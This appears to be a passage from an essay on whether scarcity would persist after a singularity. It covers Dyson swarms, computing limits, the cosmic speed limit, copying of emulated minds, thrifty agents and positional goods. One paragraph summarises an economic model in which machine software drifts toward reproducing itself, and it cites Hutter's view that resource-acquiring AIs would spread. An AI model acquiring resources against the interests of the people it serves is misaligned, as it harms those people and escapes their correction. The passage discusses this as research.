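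However, a swarm doesn't need the whole planet. The 4 kilograms per square metre would make a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think a film about a five-hundredth as thick, on stiffer struts, is more likely. Enough film for a complete sphere would weigh about a thousandth as much as Mercury. Even if half the launch energy turned into heat on the ground and the surface could get no hotter than 1,000 K, machines could launch that much in just over 20 years, plus some time for struts and engines. So although dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years looks implausible, building a swarm within decades does not, provided the machines need no human labour. That condition is the most doubtful part of the estimate, since no industry on Earth meets it yet.

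### How much computing could the Sun power?

A machine economy would probably spend much of its energy on computing, which has a minimum energy cost. To erase a bit, a computer resets a memory cell to 0 whether it held 0 or 1. Two possible states become one, so the memory becomes less disordered. Total disorder, or entropy, cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses. At a temperature T, that requires a minimum amount of heat, known as Landauer's limit:

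E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10^-23 joules per kelvin. At 300 K, the minimum is 2.9×10^-21 joules. If all of the Sun's 3.8×10^26 watts went into erasing bits, computers could therefore erase about 1.3×10^47 of them per second. The astronomer Jason Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, also accounts for the entropy that starlight and waste heat carry. His formula gives about 1.7×10^47 at the same temperature, so the rough figure holds up well.

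Colder computers could do more with the same energy, since each erasure at 30 K takes a tenth as much as at 300 K. But a surface at 30 K radiates only a ten-thousandth as much heat, so the swarm would need 10,000 times the area. A complete sphere at 300 K would have a radius of about 1.7 times Earth's distance from the Sun, and one at 30 K would extend more than five times as far out as Neptune. Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020) found strongly diminishing returns to size, and his later paper concludes that small, hot spheres generally make the best use of material.

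Reversible computers would make a bigger difference. They keep enough information to run every step backwards, so in principle they can calculate without erasing anything. The figure of 10^47 therefore limits only erasures, and the number of calculations could be much higher. But reversible computers would still have to erase bits to create blank memory and to correct errors, as Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Nobody knows how rare those errors could become, so nobody can say how many calculations the Sun could power. Memory would also run out eventually. By their estimate, even a supercluster, a vast group of galaxies, contains only enough matter to store about 10^69 bits.

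Sandberg and colleagues also argued that an advanced civilisation should save its energy for later. The faint radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K and will cool to about 10^-30 K in about 1.4 trillion years. Energy saved until then could erase about 10^30 times as many bits. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, replied that this assumes a computer has to release its entropy into that radiation. Today's universe is full of hot and cold matter that can absorb entropy instead, and the resources this uses up do not depend on the temperature of space. They argue that waiting brings no gain until a civilisation has taken over all the matter it can reach and used up the temperature differences within it.

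Bennett and colleagues' reply is convincing for the universe as it is now, though they doubt that their simple model would hold in the very distant future. The reply matters for scarcity because it removes the original argument's reason for powerful machines to leave most resources untouched for a trillion years, and it gives them an incentive to take control of as much matter as possible.

### Why exponential growth must end

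Once an economy uses all the Sun's light, it can keep increasing its energy supply mainly by reaching other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years its machines can have reached at most the stars within t light-years. If c is the speed of light, the volume of that sphere is

V = (4/3)π(ct)^3.

The volume of space a civilisation can reach grows with the cube of time at most, so its yearly growth rate falls as 3/t, from 3 per cent after 100 years to 0.3 per cent after 1,000 years and 0.0003 per cent after a million. Exponential growth keeps the same percentage, so it eventually overtakes the cube. The Sun's neighbourhood has about four stars per thousand cubic light-years. At that density, an economy that already used all the Sun's light and kept growing by 2 per cent a year would, after roughly 800 years, need more stars than it could have reached. If it doubled every year,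 it would need nearly 20 Suns by the time a ship travelling at the speed of light arrived at the nearest star.

Actual expansion would be slower still. The Milky Way is a thin disc, so once the sphere is wider than the disc is thick, the number of stars within reach grows at a rate closer to the square of time than to the cube. Ord calculates that ships with a top speed of 10 per cent of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth of the matter.

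Energy would not be the main obstacle to reaching other galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours or less of the Sun's output could launch small self-copying probes towards every galaxy within their reach. The probes could reach about 116 million bright galaxies at half the speed of light and about 4 billion, or 36 times as many, at 99 per cent of it. If the distance they covered simply doubled with their speed, they would reach only about eight times as many. The increase is larger because the expansion of space slows coasting probes, and affects the slower ones more.

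Distance also makes resources less useful to anyone who stays at home, so although expansion can multiply the total, it would mostly benefit those who travel. If Earth had a shortage, a shipment from a star a few hundred light-years away would take centuries to arrive. A shipment from another galaxy would take too long to help on any timescale that matters to a human.

### The reachable universe and the cost of delay

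Because the expansion of space is accelerating, distant galaxies are moving out of reach. Ord estimates that a signal sent today at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies, fewer than 5 per cent of those astronomers can observe in principle.

Measured in today's distances, the radius of this region shrinks by about one light-year each year, and its volume by about one part in 5 billion. Ord puts the loss at about three galaxies a year. A delay of a million years would put about 0.02 per cent of the total out of reach, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. After some 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of our Local Group would remain within reach.

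Ord concludes that there is little need to hurry. Waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by one part in 5 billion, since the improvement applies to all 20 billion galaxies. The argument holds even for someone who values every galaxy equally, but not for anyone who expects a rival to get there first, because they could then lose far more from a short delay than the three galaxies a year's wait would otherwise forfeit.

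These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. Measurements by DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, cast some doubt on this. *Extended Dark Energy analysis using DESI DR2 BAO measurements* (2025) reported a deviation of about 3 sigma, which chance alone would produce about once in 370 trials. Results collected in *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) range from 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on which observations of exploding stars researchers add. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before claiming a discovery. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) argues that the data fit constant dark energy.

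If the acceleration eventually stopped, a patient civilisation could reach an unlimited number of galaxies. This might happen under the best-fitting model of changing dark energy. *ΛCDM* (2025) reports that dark energy's pressure in that model, which is negative while it drives the acceleration, later becomes strongly positive. But that prediction extends a simple formula far beyond the data, so it is weak evidence about the next 100 billion years. Ord adds that most matter might have decayed before anyone arrived, and that expanding civilisations would eventually meet and have to divide what was left. The total amount within reach is therefore much less certain than the speed limit, which would rule out lasting exponential growth whether or not the acceleration stopped.

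### Could value grow without more matter or energy?

The limits so far apply to matter and energy. The objection is that economic output measures value, which could keep growing long after energy use had levelled off. A good film takes no more electricity to show than a bad one, and a new drug can work better than an old one while containing fewer atoms. Possible designs are also plentiful, since even 300 bits can be arranged in more ways than there are atoms in the observable universe.

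Hanson has replied that the value people can get from each atom must have a limit too. Arithmetic supports this over long periods. If output doubled every 15 years, as it has in the industrial era, it would grow by a factor of about 10^200 in 10,000 years. Even at the speed of light, machines could reach only part of the Milky Way in that time, and the whole galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would have to yield more than 10^130 times the value of today's entire world economy.

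A limited amount of matter and energy in a limited space can take only a finite number of distinguishable forms, so one of them must be the best, or tie for best. Sandberg and colleagues argue that producing value takes resources, whether value lies in the state of the world or in what people do, because something has to change. A defender of endless growth could reply that statisticians measure growth by comparing years that are close together. If people found every year's goods 2 per cent better than the last, the yearly gains could in principle multiply to any number. But people would have to keep noticing and wanting improvements for thousands of years, with minds that also consist of a limited number of atoms.

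This shows that growth in value has to end, but not when, because the laws of physics don't specify how much better the best arrangement would be than today's world. The objection is therefore right that the Sun's output can't be used to date the end of economic growth, and Hanson is right that today's growth rates can't last forever. Value per atom might rise a thousandfold or a trillionfold. A trillionfold rise would transform life, but it would take only 40 doublings, or 40 years at one doubling a year.

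Better designs could make human wants very cheap to meet, but they would not end scarcity. An agent with unlimited wants would value each remaining joule more, because it could do more with it.

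## Would the number of minds grow until resources were scarce again?

More resources make each mind richer only if the number of minds grows more slowly than the resources do. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would catch up. As the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) summarizes the argument, better conditions let the poor raise more surviving children, which makes them poor again. Suppose a valley feeds 100 villagers and a better plough lets it feed 200. Everyone eats well for a few decades, more children survive, and the village grows until each of its 200 people has as little as before. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) gives the general argument that if resources grow by a constant amount and population by a constant percentage, population soon reaches the limit of what resources can support, and poverty then keeps it there.

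Industrial societies escaped this kind of scarcity because output grew faster than population. Between 2000 and 2019, world output doubled while population rose by about a quarter, so output per person rose by about 60 per cent. People also chose to have fewer children as they got richer, and biology limits how fast humans can multiply in any case. Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) mentions the Hutterites, a religious group that he says averaged nine children per family for a century. At that rate, a population would double about every 12 years, far too slowly to keep pace with an economy that doubled every year.

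Hanson doubted that the escape would last forever. It has lasted only about a dozen generations, and if children inherit the wish for a large family, that wish will become more common. Suppose one person in a thousand belonged to a group with nine children per couple, all the children stayed and had as many children themselves, and the rest of the population stayed the same size. The group would be in the majority within five generations. But many children might leave the group, and five generations is a long time in a fast-growing economy.

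### Copies that can start work at once

Hanson's essay is about "uploads", his word for emulated human brains, in a world where nobody can yet program a human-level AI from scratch. Each copy could start work at once, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build computers and bodies for them, provided somebody paid.

His example is a contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life she considers worth living. The copy needs no savings because it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. It then faces the same decision. Each new lawyer lowers the pay for contract law, and the copying continues until pay reaches the lowest amount she would accept. Pay would fall this far even if most uploads refused to be copied, as long as a few were willing and didn't conspire to keep their numbers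 down. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, even though there would be more lawyers than ever.

Hanson saw two points at which the copying of uploads might end. It might stop at a "values limit", where no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. Or it might continue to a "subsistence limit", where a lower standard of living would reduce the copies' output so much that they could not afford even that. With present-day values, copying would stop early, since few people would choose to work for bare subsistence. Hanson expected it to go further because copying selects for minds that accept less, and lenders would look for such minds. He also noted that total wealth should rise throughout, even as wealth per copy fell.

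His later book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulated brains who mostly earn close to subsistence. Subsistence for such a mind could be very cheap. In IEEE Spectrum he suggested that pay might just cover the rent on a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of space, a few watts and a network connection. The 1994 essay describes a body 7 millimetres tall that thinks about 260 times as fast as a human and uses about 16 watts. Humanity's present power use could run more than a trillion of them. Nobody has built the molecular computers this would take, so this is only an illustration of how far population might grow before energy ran short.

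*ems evolve* (2017) objects that the society in Hanson's book looks unstable, because minds stranger than human ones would soon change it. Hanson had said much the same in 1994, and after a Singularity such minds would exist from the start. But the paper adds that the worry about evolution applies even without emulated brains, wherever power is so widely spread that a central government might fail to enforce its rules.

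Bostrom discusses this more general case in chapter 11 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He uses the term "multipolar scenario" for a world in which no single agent takes over. According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of the chapter, he expects that if each newcomer receives a share of a common pool, the population of emulations or other AIs will grow until resources constrain it. Suppose ten minds share an income of 1,000 equally, and one of them makes 90 copies of itself. There are now 100 minds, and each one's share falls from 100 to 10. The copier and its copies receive 910 in total, while the other nine minds receive 90 instead of 900. Every mind therefore has a reason to copy itself before the others do.

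Bostrom's remedy is to make parents pay for their offspring. The copier's family would then have to live on its original 100, and the other nine minds would lose nothing. This works for income from property, but it does not deal with Hanson's lawyer, whose copies earn their own living and reduce other lawyers' income by competing with them.

### When copying would stop

The condition for stopping is simple. Let w be what one more copy would earn and c its subsistence cost. Making the copy pays as long as w is greater than c, and copying stops when

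w = c.

An owner who saw the copies as mere software would use the same test, running another copy only if it brought in more money than its hardware and electricity cost.

If the population of minds doubles every month, it grows 1,024-fold in ten months, so it catches up with a thousandfold rise in resources in less than a year and a millionfold rise in 20 months. The table shows one such case, assuming that output is the square root of the product of resources and the number of minds, that each mind earns what one more mind would add to output, and that the owners of the resources receive the rest.

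| Stage | Resources | Subsistence cost | Minds | Pay per mind | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 400 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Resources rise a thousandfold | 400,000 | 1 | 100 | 32 | 3,200 |
| Ten months of copying | 400,000 | 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Subsistence cost halves, and copying resumes | 400,000 | 0.5 | 400,000 | 0.5 | 200,000 |

The minds are rich for a few months and then earn what they did at the start. Meanwhile, copying alone raises the owners' income about thirtyfold, so they have a strong motive to pay for it. When engineers make minds cheaper to run, the number of minds grows and each one earns less.

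A population of minds can't double every month for long unless its computers do too, and robot factories that double once a year would be much too slow. This limit probably would not protect the minds' standard of living in the early period. If more minds are ready to run than there are chips to run them, they compete for the chips, and the rent rises until it takes everything they earn above their other costs. Since that rent is part of the subsistence cost, w would then equal c. The Malthusian state could therefore arrive long before matter or energy ran out, while most of the Sun's light was still unused. It would be even harder to avoid in the late period, because resources could then grow at most with the cube of time.

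### Agents that save and expand

Resources could become scarce again even if nobody made copies. In a conversation with Patel, Trammell compared a person who eventually wants no more capital with one who always wants more, perhaps to explore the universe. The second person has reason to save more, so in the long run she owns most of the wealth.

Take two equally rich groups that earn the same return. One spends 1 per cent of its wealth each year and the other 5 per cent. Each year the thrifty group's wealth, relative to the other's, is multiplied by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042. Over a century that comes to a factor of about 62, and the thrifty group owns about 98 per cent of the total. The rate of return drops out of the calculation because both groups earn it. The thrifty group need not start out rich, either:

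| Thrifty group's share at the start | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 400 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 98% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 38% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 0.4% | 94% |

This prediction differs from the Malthusian one because the thrifty owners might be few and very rich, with no poor minds anywhere. Resources would still be scarce in Robbins's sense, because nearly everything would belong to somebody who had a further use for it. The two processes can also work against each other. Hanson expected selection to favour uploads that earn the highest long-run return on their wealth, including what they invest in copies. Uploads that copied themselves just because they liked company would be numerous for a while, but would end up with less wealth and fewer descendants. He therefore expected uploads to give up luxuries that didn't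 help them produce, but not to become as poor as possible.

Competition has overridden people's preferences before. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives the example of early farmers, who were worse nourished and sicker than hunter-gatherers. Farming fed more people per acre, so farmers won the fights over land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, though probably few would have chosen it. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter, quoted in Hanson's *Hutter on Singularity*, expects something similar among competing AIs, with those that want to acquire resources acquiring more of them and spreading.

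Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, built an economic model in which this happens without anyone intending it. Each machine's software decides how much of its output becomes new machines and how much becomes goods for people, and the new machines run the same software. Suppose people are best off when every machine makes one replacement. If nothing held it back, a faulty program that makes 1.01 replacements would become about 21,000 times as common relative to the others after a thousand rounds. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for the faulty machines, so firms run fewer of them, which holds the fault back. But if buyers have only imperfect signs of what a machine will do, a small fault is hard to spot. As the fault gets smaller, the price penalty shrinks faster than the reproductive advantage, so small faults spread. The model's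 only stable outcome is that machines make nothing but machines and humans consume nothing.

The result holds unless the signs are perfectly accurate, but it depends on new machines inheriting their makers' software. A firm could instead install a checked master copy on every machine it built. Assadi similarly suggests that people might be able to reset AI systems whose goals had drifted. The model shows only that the result could occur in a market where nobody looks after the software.

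In another objection, Imas told Patel that people don't usually want wealth for its own sake. They want enough to live well and be admired, he said, as when industrial magnates built libraries. He also argued that if people had all the capital they wanted, returns would fall and the rich would spend more. Trammell replied that some people already seem to want unlimited wealth. He said they haven't taken over the economy because they die, and then their heirs waste the money or their foundations spend it. Imas said he had no answer to the possibility that a few such people might be enough.

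The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the gap in spending lasts for centuries, which has rarely happened among humans. The gap would be more likely to last among digital minds, which need not die and might be able to keep their goals fixed.

### What owners and communities could do alone

Owners don't have to spend their wealth on copying minds. Someone with a star's worth of energy might use it to run one enormous mind, or to think for longer. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, a list of ways the world might avoid subsistence incomes, drew several similar comments. One is that a mind spread over many bodies can grow without reproducing. Another is that specialised AIs that nobody would regard as sentient might do most of the work, so the number of minds could stay small while machines used every available watt. This is a good objection to the prediction of a vast, poor population,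 but it gives little reason to doubt that scarcity would return, because the enormous mind would use the energy too.

An owner can make this choice without anyone else's agreement, and it protects that owner's standard of living. But it doesn't protect minds that live by selling their work, because their pay depends on how many copies other owners make. Hanson thought some families of copies might limit their numbers to keep their prices up, as software companies do. That would work only while no rival family could do the job as well.

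The answer also depends on whether one measures average or median income. If a million minds earn 1 each and a single owner receives a million, the average income is about 2, but the median is still 1. Restraint by rich owners could keep the average far above subsistence while nearly every mind lived close to it.

Whole communities could also limit their numbers if defence were much easier than attack. *Non-Malthusian Scenarios* suggests that nations, or even families, might then do this and keep everyone else out. Assadi likewise counts a strong defensive advantage among the three conditions that could stop competitive pressure, and it is the only one that needs no cooperation between rivals. But as before, most minds would live in the communities that set no limit, and their incomes would still fall.

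Some people think a low income per mind would do little harm. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, from the same reading group, one participant argues that poor emulations would work long hours but need never feel hunger, cold or pain, and that their surroundings would look luxurious to us because virtual scenery costs very little. Another replies that minds which ignored such comforts and concentrated on work would drive out the rest. Bostrom was unsure whether emulations would be happy to work all the time. He also warned that later minds might not be conscious if consciousness didn't help them earn wages.

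If living well didn't reduce a mind's output, good lives would survive competition without anyone having to enforce them. But if it made a mind even 1 per cent less productive, competition would tend to eliminate good lives, and only a rule that bound every competitor could preserve them.

### What would need a worldwide rule

Assadi's other two conditions are a world government and strong coordination between many powers. Either could limit copying. Hanson pointed out in 1994 that a ban in some countries would only delay growth in the number of minds until another country allowed copying, and that even a world government might miss people who made copies in secret. In IEEE Spectrum he wrote that restrictions would fail without "global and draconian enforcement", because cheap robots would create so much wealth that a black market would appear. Hutter thinks copying will stay cheap unless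 someone installs worldwide copy protection.

Exponential growth makes small failures of enforcement serious. One mind that escaped the limit and doubled every month would have more copies than there are people today in 33 months. The best hope for enforcement is that those copies would need billions of computers, which are harder to hide than a file because they need factories and power and give off heat. Inspectors could count chips and power stations much more easily than minds. They might still fail if each mind needed only a few watts, since a small hidden site could then hold a large population.

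A flat tax on wealth might counter the growing share of the thrifty, but only if the government pays the money back in a way that favours the poorer group. If both groups in Trammell's comparison lose 2 per cent a year and get nothing back, the gap between them grows as before. If the groups have equal numbers and every member receives the same payment, the thrifty group's share settles at about 81 per cent instead of approaching 100. But if some of the thrifty moved their wealth beyond the government's reach, it would grow untaxed until it exceeded everything the government could tax, so a lasting remedy would again have to cover everyone.

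Equal payments to every mind would also recreate Bostrom's common pool, since a family could get more money by making more copies. Hanson preferred to tax uploads and copies and to compensate the people made worse off by their arrival. He admitted that this would take money from the poor and give it to the relatively rich if each copy is counted separately.

A participant in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion proposed giving each family of copies a fixed income and set of votes, however many members it had. That would remove the reward for copying, but someone would have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a new family. The proposal therefore included a yearly quota for new families, tied to economic growth. It also assumed a monopoly of force to uphold the law between families, and another participant objected that this amounted to assuming a single authority.

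## What would people still compete for if goods were cheap?

If machines can make almost any ordinary product for next to nothing, and the number of minds stays low enough for people to enjoy the result, people may have much less to compete for. John Maynard Keynes gave the classic argument for this in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. Assuming no important wars and no important growth in population, he thought people might solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence.

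Keynes distinguished absolute needs, such as food, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which people feel only because meeting them would put them above their neighbours. He accepted that relative needs may be insatiable, since they rise with the general standard of living. But he expected people to meet their absolute needs fairly soon, and then to prefer spending their energy on something other than getting richer. He thought a fifteen-hour week would be enough to satisfy people who still wanted to work. He also expected some people to keep pursuing wealth, though others would no longer feel obliged to praise them for it.

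This argument is stronger after a Singularity than it was in 1930. Keynes had a century of ordinary growth in mind, but an economy that doubled every year would grow eightfold in three years. Absolute needs also include freedom from illness and early death. Money often can't buy these today, but a superintelligence might learn to provide them. The argument doesn't require satisfying every want, because a healthy, well-fed person who loses a contest for a beach house has much less reason to fight than a hungry person who loses a contest for food.

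Some heads of AI companies make similar predictions. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) discusses two of their slogans, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" from Anthropic and "intelligence too cheap to meter" from OpenAI. Both describe cheap thinking, which is less than an end to scarcity. Elon Musk, whose companies build AI models and robots, went further in November 2025, telling an investment forum in Washington that work would be optional within 10 to 20 years and that money would eventually stop being relevant, although electricity and mass would still be limited. That exception is large because somebody would have to decide who gets the electricity and mass, and prices are one of the main ways of doing so.

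### What happened to Keynes's forecast

The economic historian Crafts (2021) compared Keynes's predictions with British data in *The 15-Hour Week*. His figures for working hours cover only men, and the weekly average includes holidays.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | a little over 5 | 4 to 8 |
| Hours of paid work a week | 48 | 35 | 15 |
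| Share of a 20-year-old's remaining waking life spent in paid work | 38.5% | 22.8% | none given |

In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren*, Bibow (2024) finds that America and Western Europe have become at least as rich as Keynes predicted. Keynes was wrong about the fifteen-hour working week, or at least far too early. But Bibow doubts that Keynes meant it as a firm forecast for 2030, because he also wrote that people would need some work "for many ages to come".

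People did gain much more free time, but a lot of it came in retirement. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old man in 2011 could expect 58 per cent more waking hours outside paid work than his counterpart in 1931, and that about 69 per cent of the extra hours fell in retirement. Having to save for retirement helps to explain why he kept working long weeks before it. The 58 per cent overstates how right Keynes was, because it includes housework and because nearly three-quarters of the extra hours come from living longer rather than from working less.

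Economists have offered several reasons why the working week didn't shrink further. New products created new wants, and people tried to keep up with one another. Higher wages also meant that people gave up more pay for each hour they took off. This last reason would disappear if machines did the work for less than a human could live on. People might then stop working because it no longer paid enough, so a short working week would not show that they had all they wanted.

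Technology alone does not determine how much people work. Bibow points out that Americans work significantly more than Western Europeans, although the leading Western European countries have similar productivity. He also notes that leisure has become a large industry, selling things that people work to afford. Keynes had pictured leisure as an alternative to buying more.

### Goods that growth cannot multiply

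The economist Fred Hirsch took up Keynes's idea of relative needs in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), which popularized the term "positional goods." In his best-known image, each person in a crowd has a good reason to stand on tiptoe, but when everyone does it, nobody sees any better.

A housing market can work the same way. Suppose a bay has room for 100 houses, 1,000 families want one, and the richest 100 families own them. If every family's income rises a hundredfold and nothing else changes, families can bid a hundred times as much for the same houses, so the price rises about a hundredfold. The same 100 families live by the bay, and the other 900 still can't afford to.

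Machines could reduce this competition by building an artificial bay, which would satisfy people who only want to swim, but not those who want the natural coast or the most admired address. Similarly, a perfect copy of Shakespeare's First Folio would be as good to read as the original, but collectors who want a book printed in 1623 would still have to outbid each other. So how much people compete depends partly on how many insist on the original, and that could change.

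Rank is harder to multiply. A society with plenty of free time could set up thousands of new sports and competitions, so that far more people could be champions of something. That might make Keynes's relative needs easier to satisfy than they are when everybody competes for money. But only one person can be the best-known singer in the world or the most powerful person in a country.

Human attention is limited by time. Kirgis quotes the economist Herbert Simon's observation that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Eight billion people awake for 16 hours each have 128 billion hours of attention a day between them. If machines produce a thousand times as many songs, films and essays, the average work gets a thousandth as much of that time. A writer could have a million machine readers but would still have to compete with everyone else for human ones.

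In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, a talk at Google DeepMind, the economist Cowen (2026) says he has already changed how he competes for attention. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, he has written less and made about two and a half times as many in-person appearances. He expects charisma, memorable looks and face-to-face meetings to matter more as machines get better at supplying knowledge. He also expects people to keep arguing about which institutions have a right to govern, even if AIs could argue better, because people won't want to leave that decision to machines.

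Political influence can't grow with output either. If a parliament has 500 seats, one party can gain a seat only if another loses it, however rich the country becomes. Phil Trammell told Patel that people who want to shape politics, philosophy or religion could have a reason to keep accumulating wealth after meeting their own needs, because their opponents can do the same.

Trammell analyses such rivalries in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He calls goods used in them, such as weapons, legal services, marketing and computer security, "contest goods". Suppose the result depends on each side's share of total spending. If two companies in a lawsuit each spend £1 million, each has a half share. If machines then make legal work a hundred times cheaper and each company buys a hundred times as much, their shares stay the same.

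The share of the economy spent on contests would depend on how much extra spending improves the chance of winning. Beyond some point, more legal research may hardly affect a verdict, because the evidence decides the case. Lawsuits would then take up a smaller share of the economy as it grew. In a war, very large forces might leave so little to chance that the bigger side nearly always won. Each side would then have a reason to keep adding to its forces however large they already were, and cheap production would give both sides more weapons without making either safer.

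Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a world where technology has come close to its full potential. Positional goods would still be scarce, since no invention can put everybody above average. Bostrom is more concerned about purpose. If machines could do every useful task better, human effort would lose its practical point, in learning and raising children as well as in paid work. This is not scarcity in Robbins's sense, because one person's purpose need not take anything away from another person. But people who look for purpose in games and contests may create new positional goods, such as the title in a championship that bans help from machines.

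### Paying for a human

The time and company of other people would be limited too. Alex Imas expects this to shape the economy after automation. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value more because a human provides them. It includes art, live performance, teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality. Education, care, hospitality and similar local services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States.

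A job can belong to this sector even if machines do most of it. Imas gave Patel the example of a doctor's practice that automates everything except the conversation in which the doctor gives the patient a diagnosis and support. The job survives if patients will pay extra to keep a human in that conversation. Imas expects cheap machine-made goods to leave people with more money for such services, which would then take up a growing share of spending. He thinks labour's share of income may well fall, but not to zero.

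Imas's main historical evidence concerns income effects, changes in what people buy when they get richer and prices stay the same. A family whose income doubles may buy only a few more groceries but eat out three times as often. Price changes can also shift economies, as when cheap factory cloth leaves families with money for other things. He reports that Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri (2021) attribute over 75 per cent of past shifts between sectors to income effects and the rest to price effects.

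That is good evidence that people want different things as they get richer, not just more of the same, but weaker evidence that they want human providers. The study uses broad sectors such as agriculture, manufacturing and services, and many services, such as banking, involve little human contact that customers would pay extra for. Also, until recently, customers usually had to hire people to get a service at all, so we can't tell from the data how many would have chosen a machine of equal or better quality.

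Imas also points out that in 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and that the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. This fits his theory, although a family may pay for a private school because of its exam results or the other pupils' parents rather than for contact with its teachers.

His experiments test more directly why people want things. He and Kristóf Madarász offered people a product and told some of them that a randomly chosen group would have no chance to get it. Being told this roughly doubled what people were willing to pay for the same product. The participants were anonymous, so they couldn't use it to show off, and because the exclusion was random, they couldn't infer anything about quality from it. Some people apparently value having what others can't have, even when nobody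 will know they have it.

With Graelin Mandel, Imas then tested whether machine-made goods have the same appeal. People bid real money for art prints. The researchers told some bidders that a human had made the print and others that AI had been involved, and varied whether it was the only copy or one of 500. Being the only copy raised the print's value by 44 per cent when bidders were told a human had made it and by 21 per cent when they were told AI had been involved.

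Imas concludes that people see AI-made work as reproducible even when only one copy exists. But an increase of 21 per cent suggests that machine-made goods can be exclusive, so a company could sell single copies made by robots to people who want what nobody else has. The size of the effect is uncertain, because Imas told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the price of the AI prints, which conflicts with the figure in his essay. Art is also a favourable case for his theory, since buyers often care who made a picture, while few people ask who made their washing machine.

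### What the Mongolian forecaster missed

Trammell doubts that human services will keep a large share of spending in the long run, but he begins with a simple model in which they do. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human services. A person's satisfaction is

10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and humans only 1, so this person doesn't care especially about human services. If L stays at 1 while K grows, and prices reflect how much people value one more unit of each, spending changes as follows:

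| Machine-made goods per person (K) | Share of spending on machine-made goods | Share on human services |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 9% |
| 5 | 48% | 52% |
| 10 | 1% | 99% |

The machines' share collapses because people get close to the limit of 10. An eleventh unit of machine-made goods is almost worthless to them, while another concert is worth as much as before. A mild preference for human services is therefore enough for those services to dominate the economy, as long as the limit stays fixed.

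Trammell thinks the limit will move. He gives the example of a forecaster in Mongolia in the year 1000, who expects that people will one day have all the horses, cheese and yurts they could want, and will then spend nearly all their money on songs, because a song will always need a singer. A thousand years later, people still spend almost none of their money on singers. They buy cars and phones instead, which no number of horses could replace. After a Singularity, machines could also invent new goods like these. In the model, such inventions keep raising the limit from 10 to 20, then to 100 and beyond, so people never get close enough to it to lose interest in what machines make.

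He gives soft drinks as a modern example. Americans drink far more of them than they did in 1940, and the Coca-Cola Company can limit the supply of its original drink to keep the price up. Yet that drink's share of sales has fallen from over 50 per cent to under 20, because the growth came largely from new drinks. Only the company can make Coca-Cola, much as only humans can provide human company, but this didn't stop people from spending their money on other drinks.

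Human services also take time to enjoy, so people may skip even a free concert if they would enjoy an evening of machine-made entertainment more. Trammell expects the same of taxis. Once driverless taxis are cheap and a robot carries the bags, most riders may refuse a human driver at any price. Limited attention can therefore reduce demand for human services as well as support it, since a human performer competes for the same evening as everything machines can offer.

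Imas and Trammell interpret the comparison between rich and poor households differently. Imas suggests looking at what billionaires buy today, which includes handmade clothes and a lot of personal service. In a comment under Imas's essay, Trammell replied that this resembles predicting how an American with $40,000 a year would spend it by studying a medieval Englishman with 40 times the average income of his day. The Englishman may have had many servants, but he couldn't buy a car. Trammell also cites the economist Joachim Hubmer, who found that richer American households spend a larger share of their money on labour-intensive goods, yet labour's share of income fell as the country got richer. Hubmer attributes the fall to new uses for machines, which outweighed the change in tastes.

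The Mongolian example shows that a list of today's goods is a poor guide to future spending. It is weaker evidence about human services in general, because singing is a narrow category. A forecaster who had also counted teachers, nurses and cooks would have done better. People also invent new human services, and Imas notes that six in ten of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. Trammell himself acknowledges that some human activities may never lose their appeal, since people spend more to watch humans play chess than to watch computers, which play better.

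Trammell's argument still seems stronger over centuries, because a superintelligence could keep inventing products of every kind, while the hours that humans can offer one another would grow only with the number of humans. Imas's argument is more plausible for the early period, when people have more money but few completely new things to spend it on. People would not run out of things to want in either case. They would compete mainly for one another's time if Imas is right, and also for machines' newest inventions if Trammell is right.

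### The condition that decides between them

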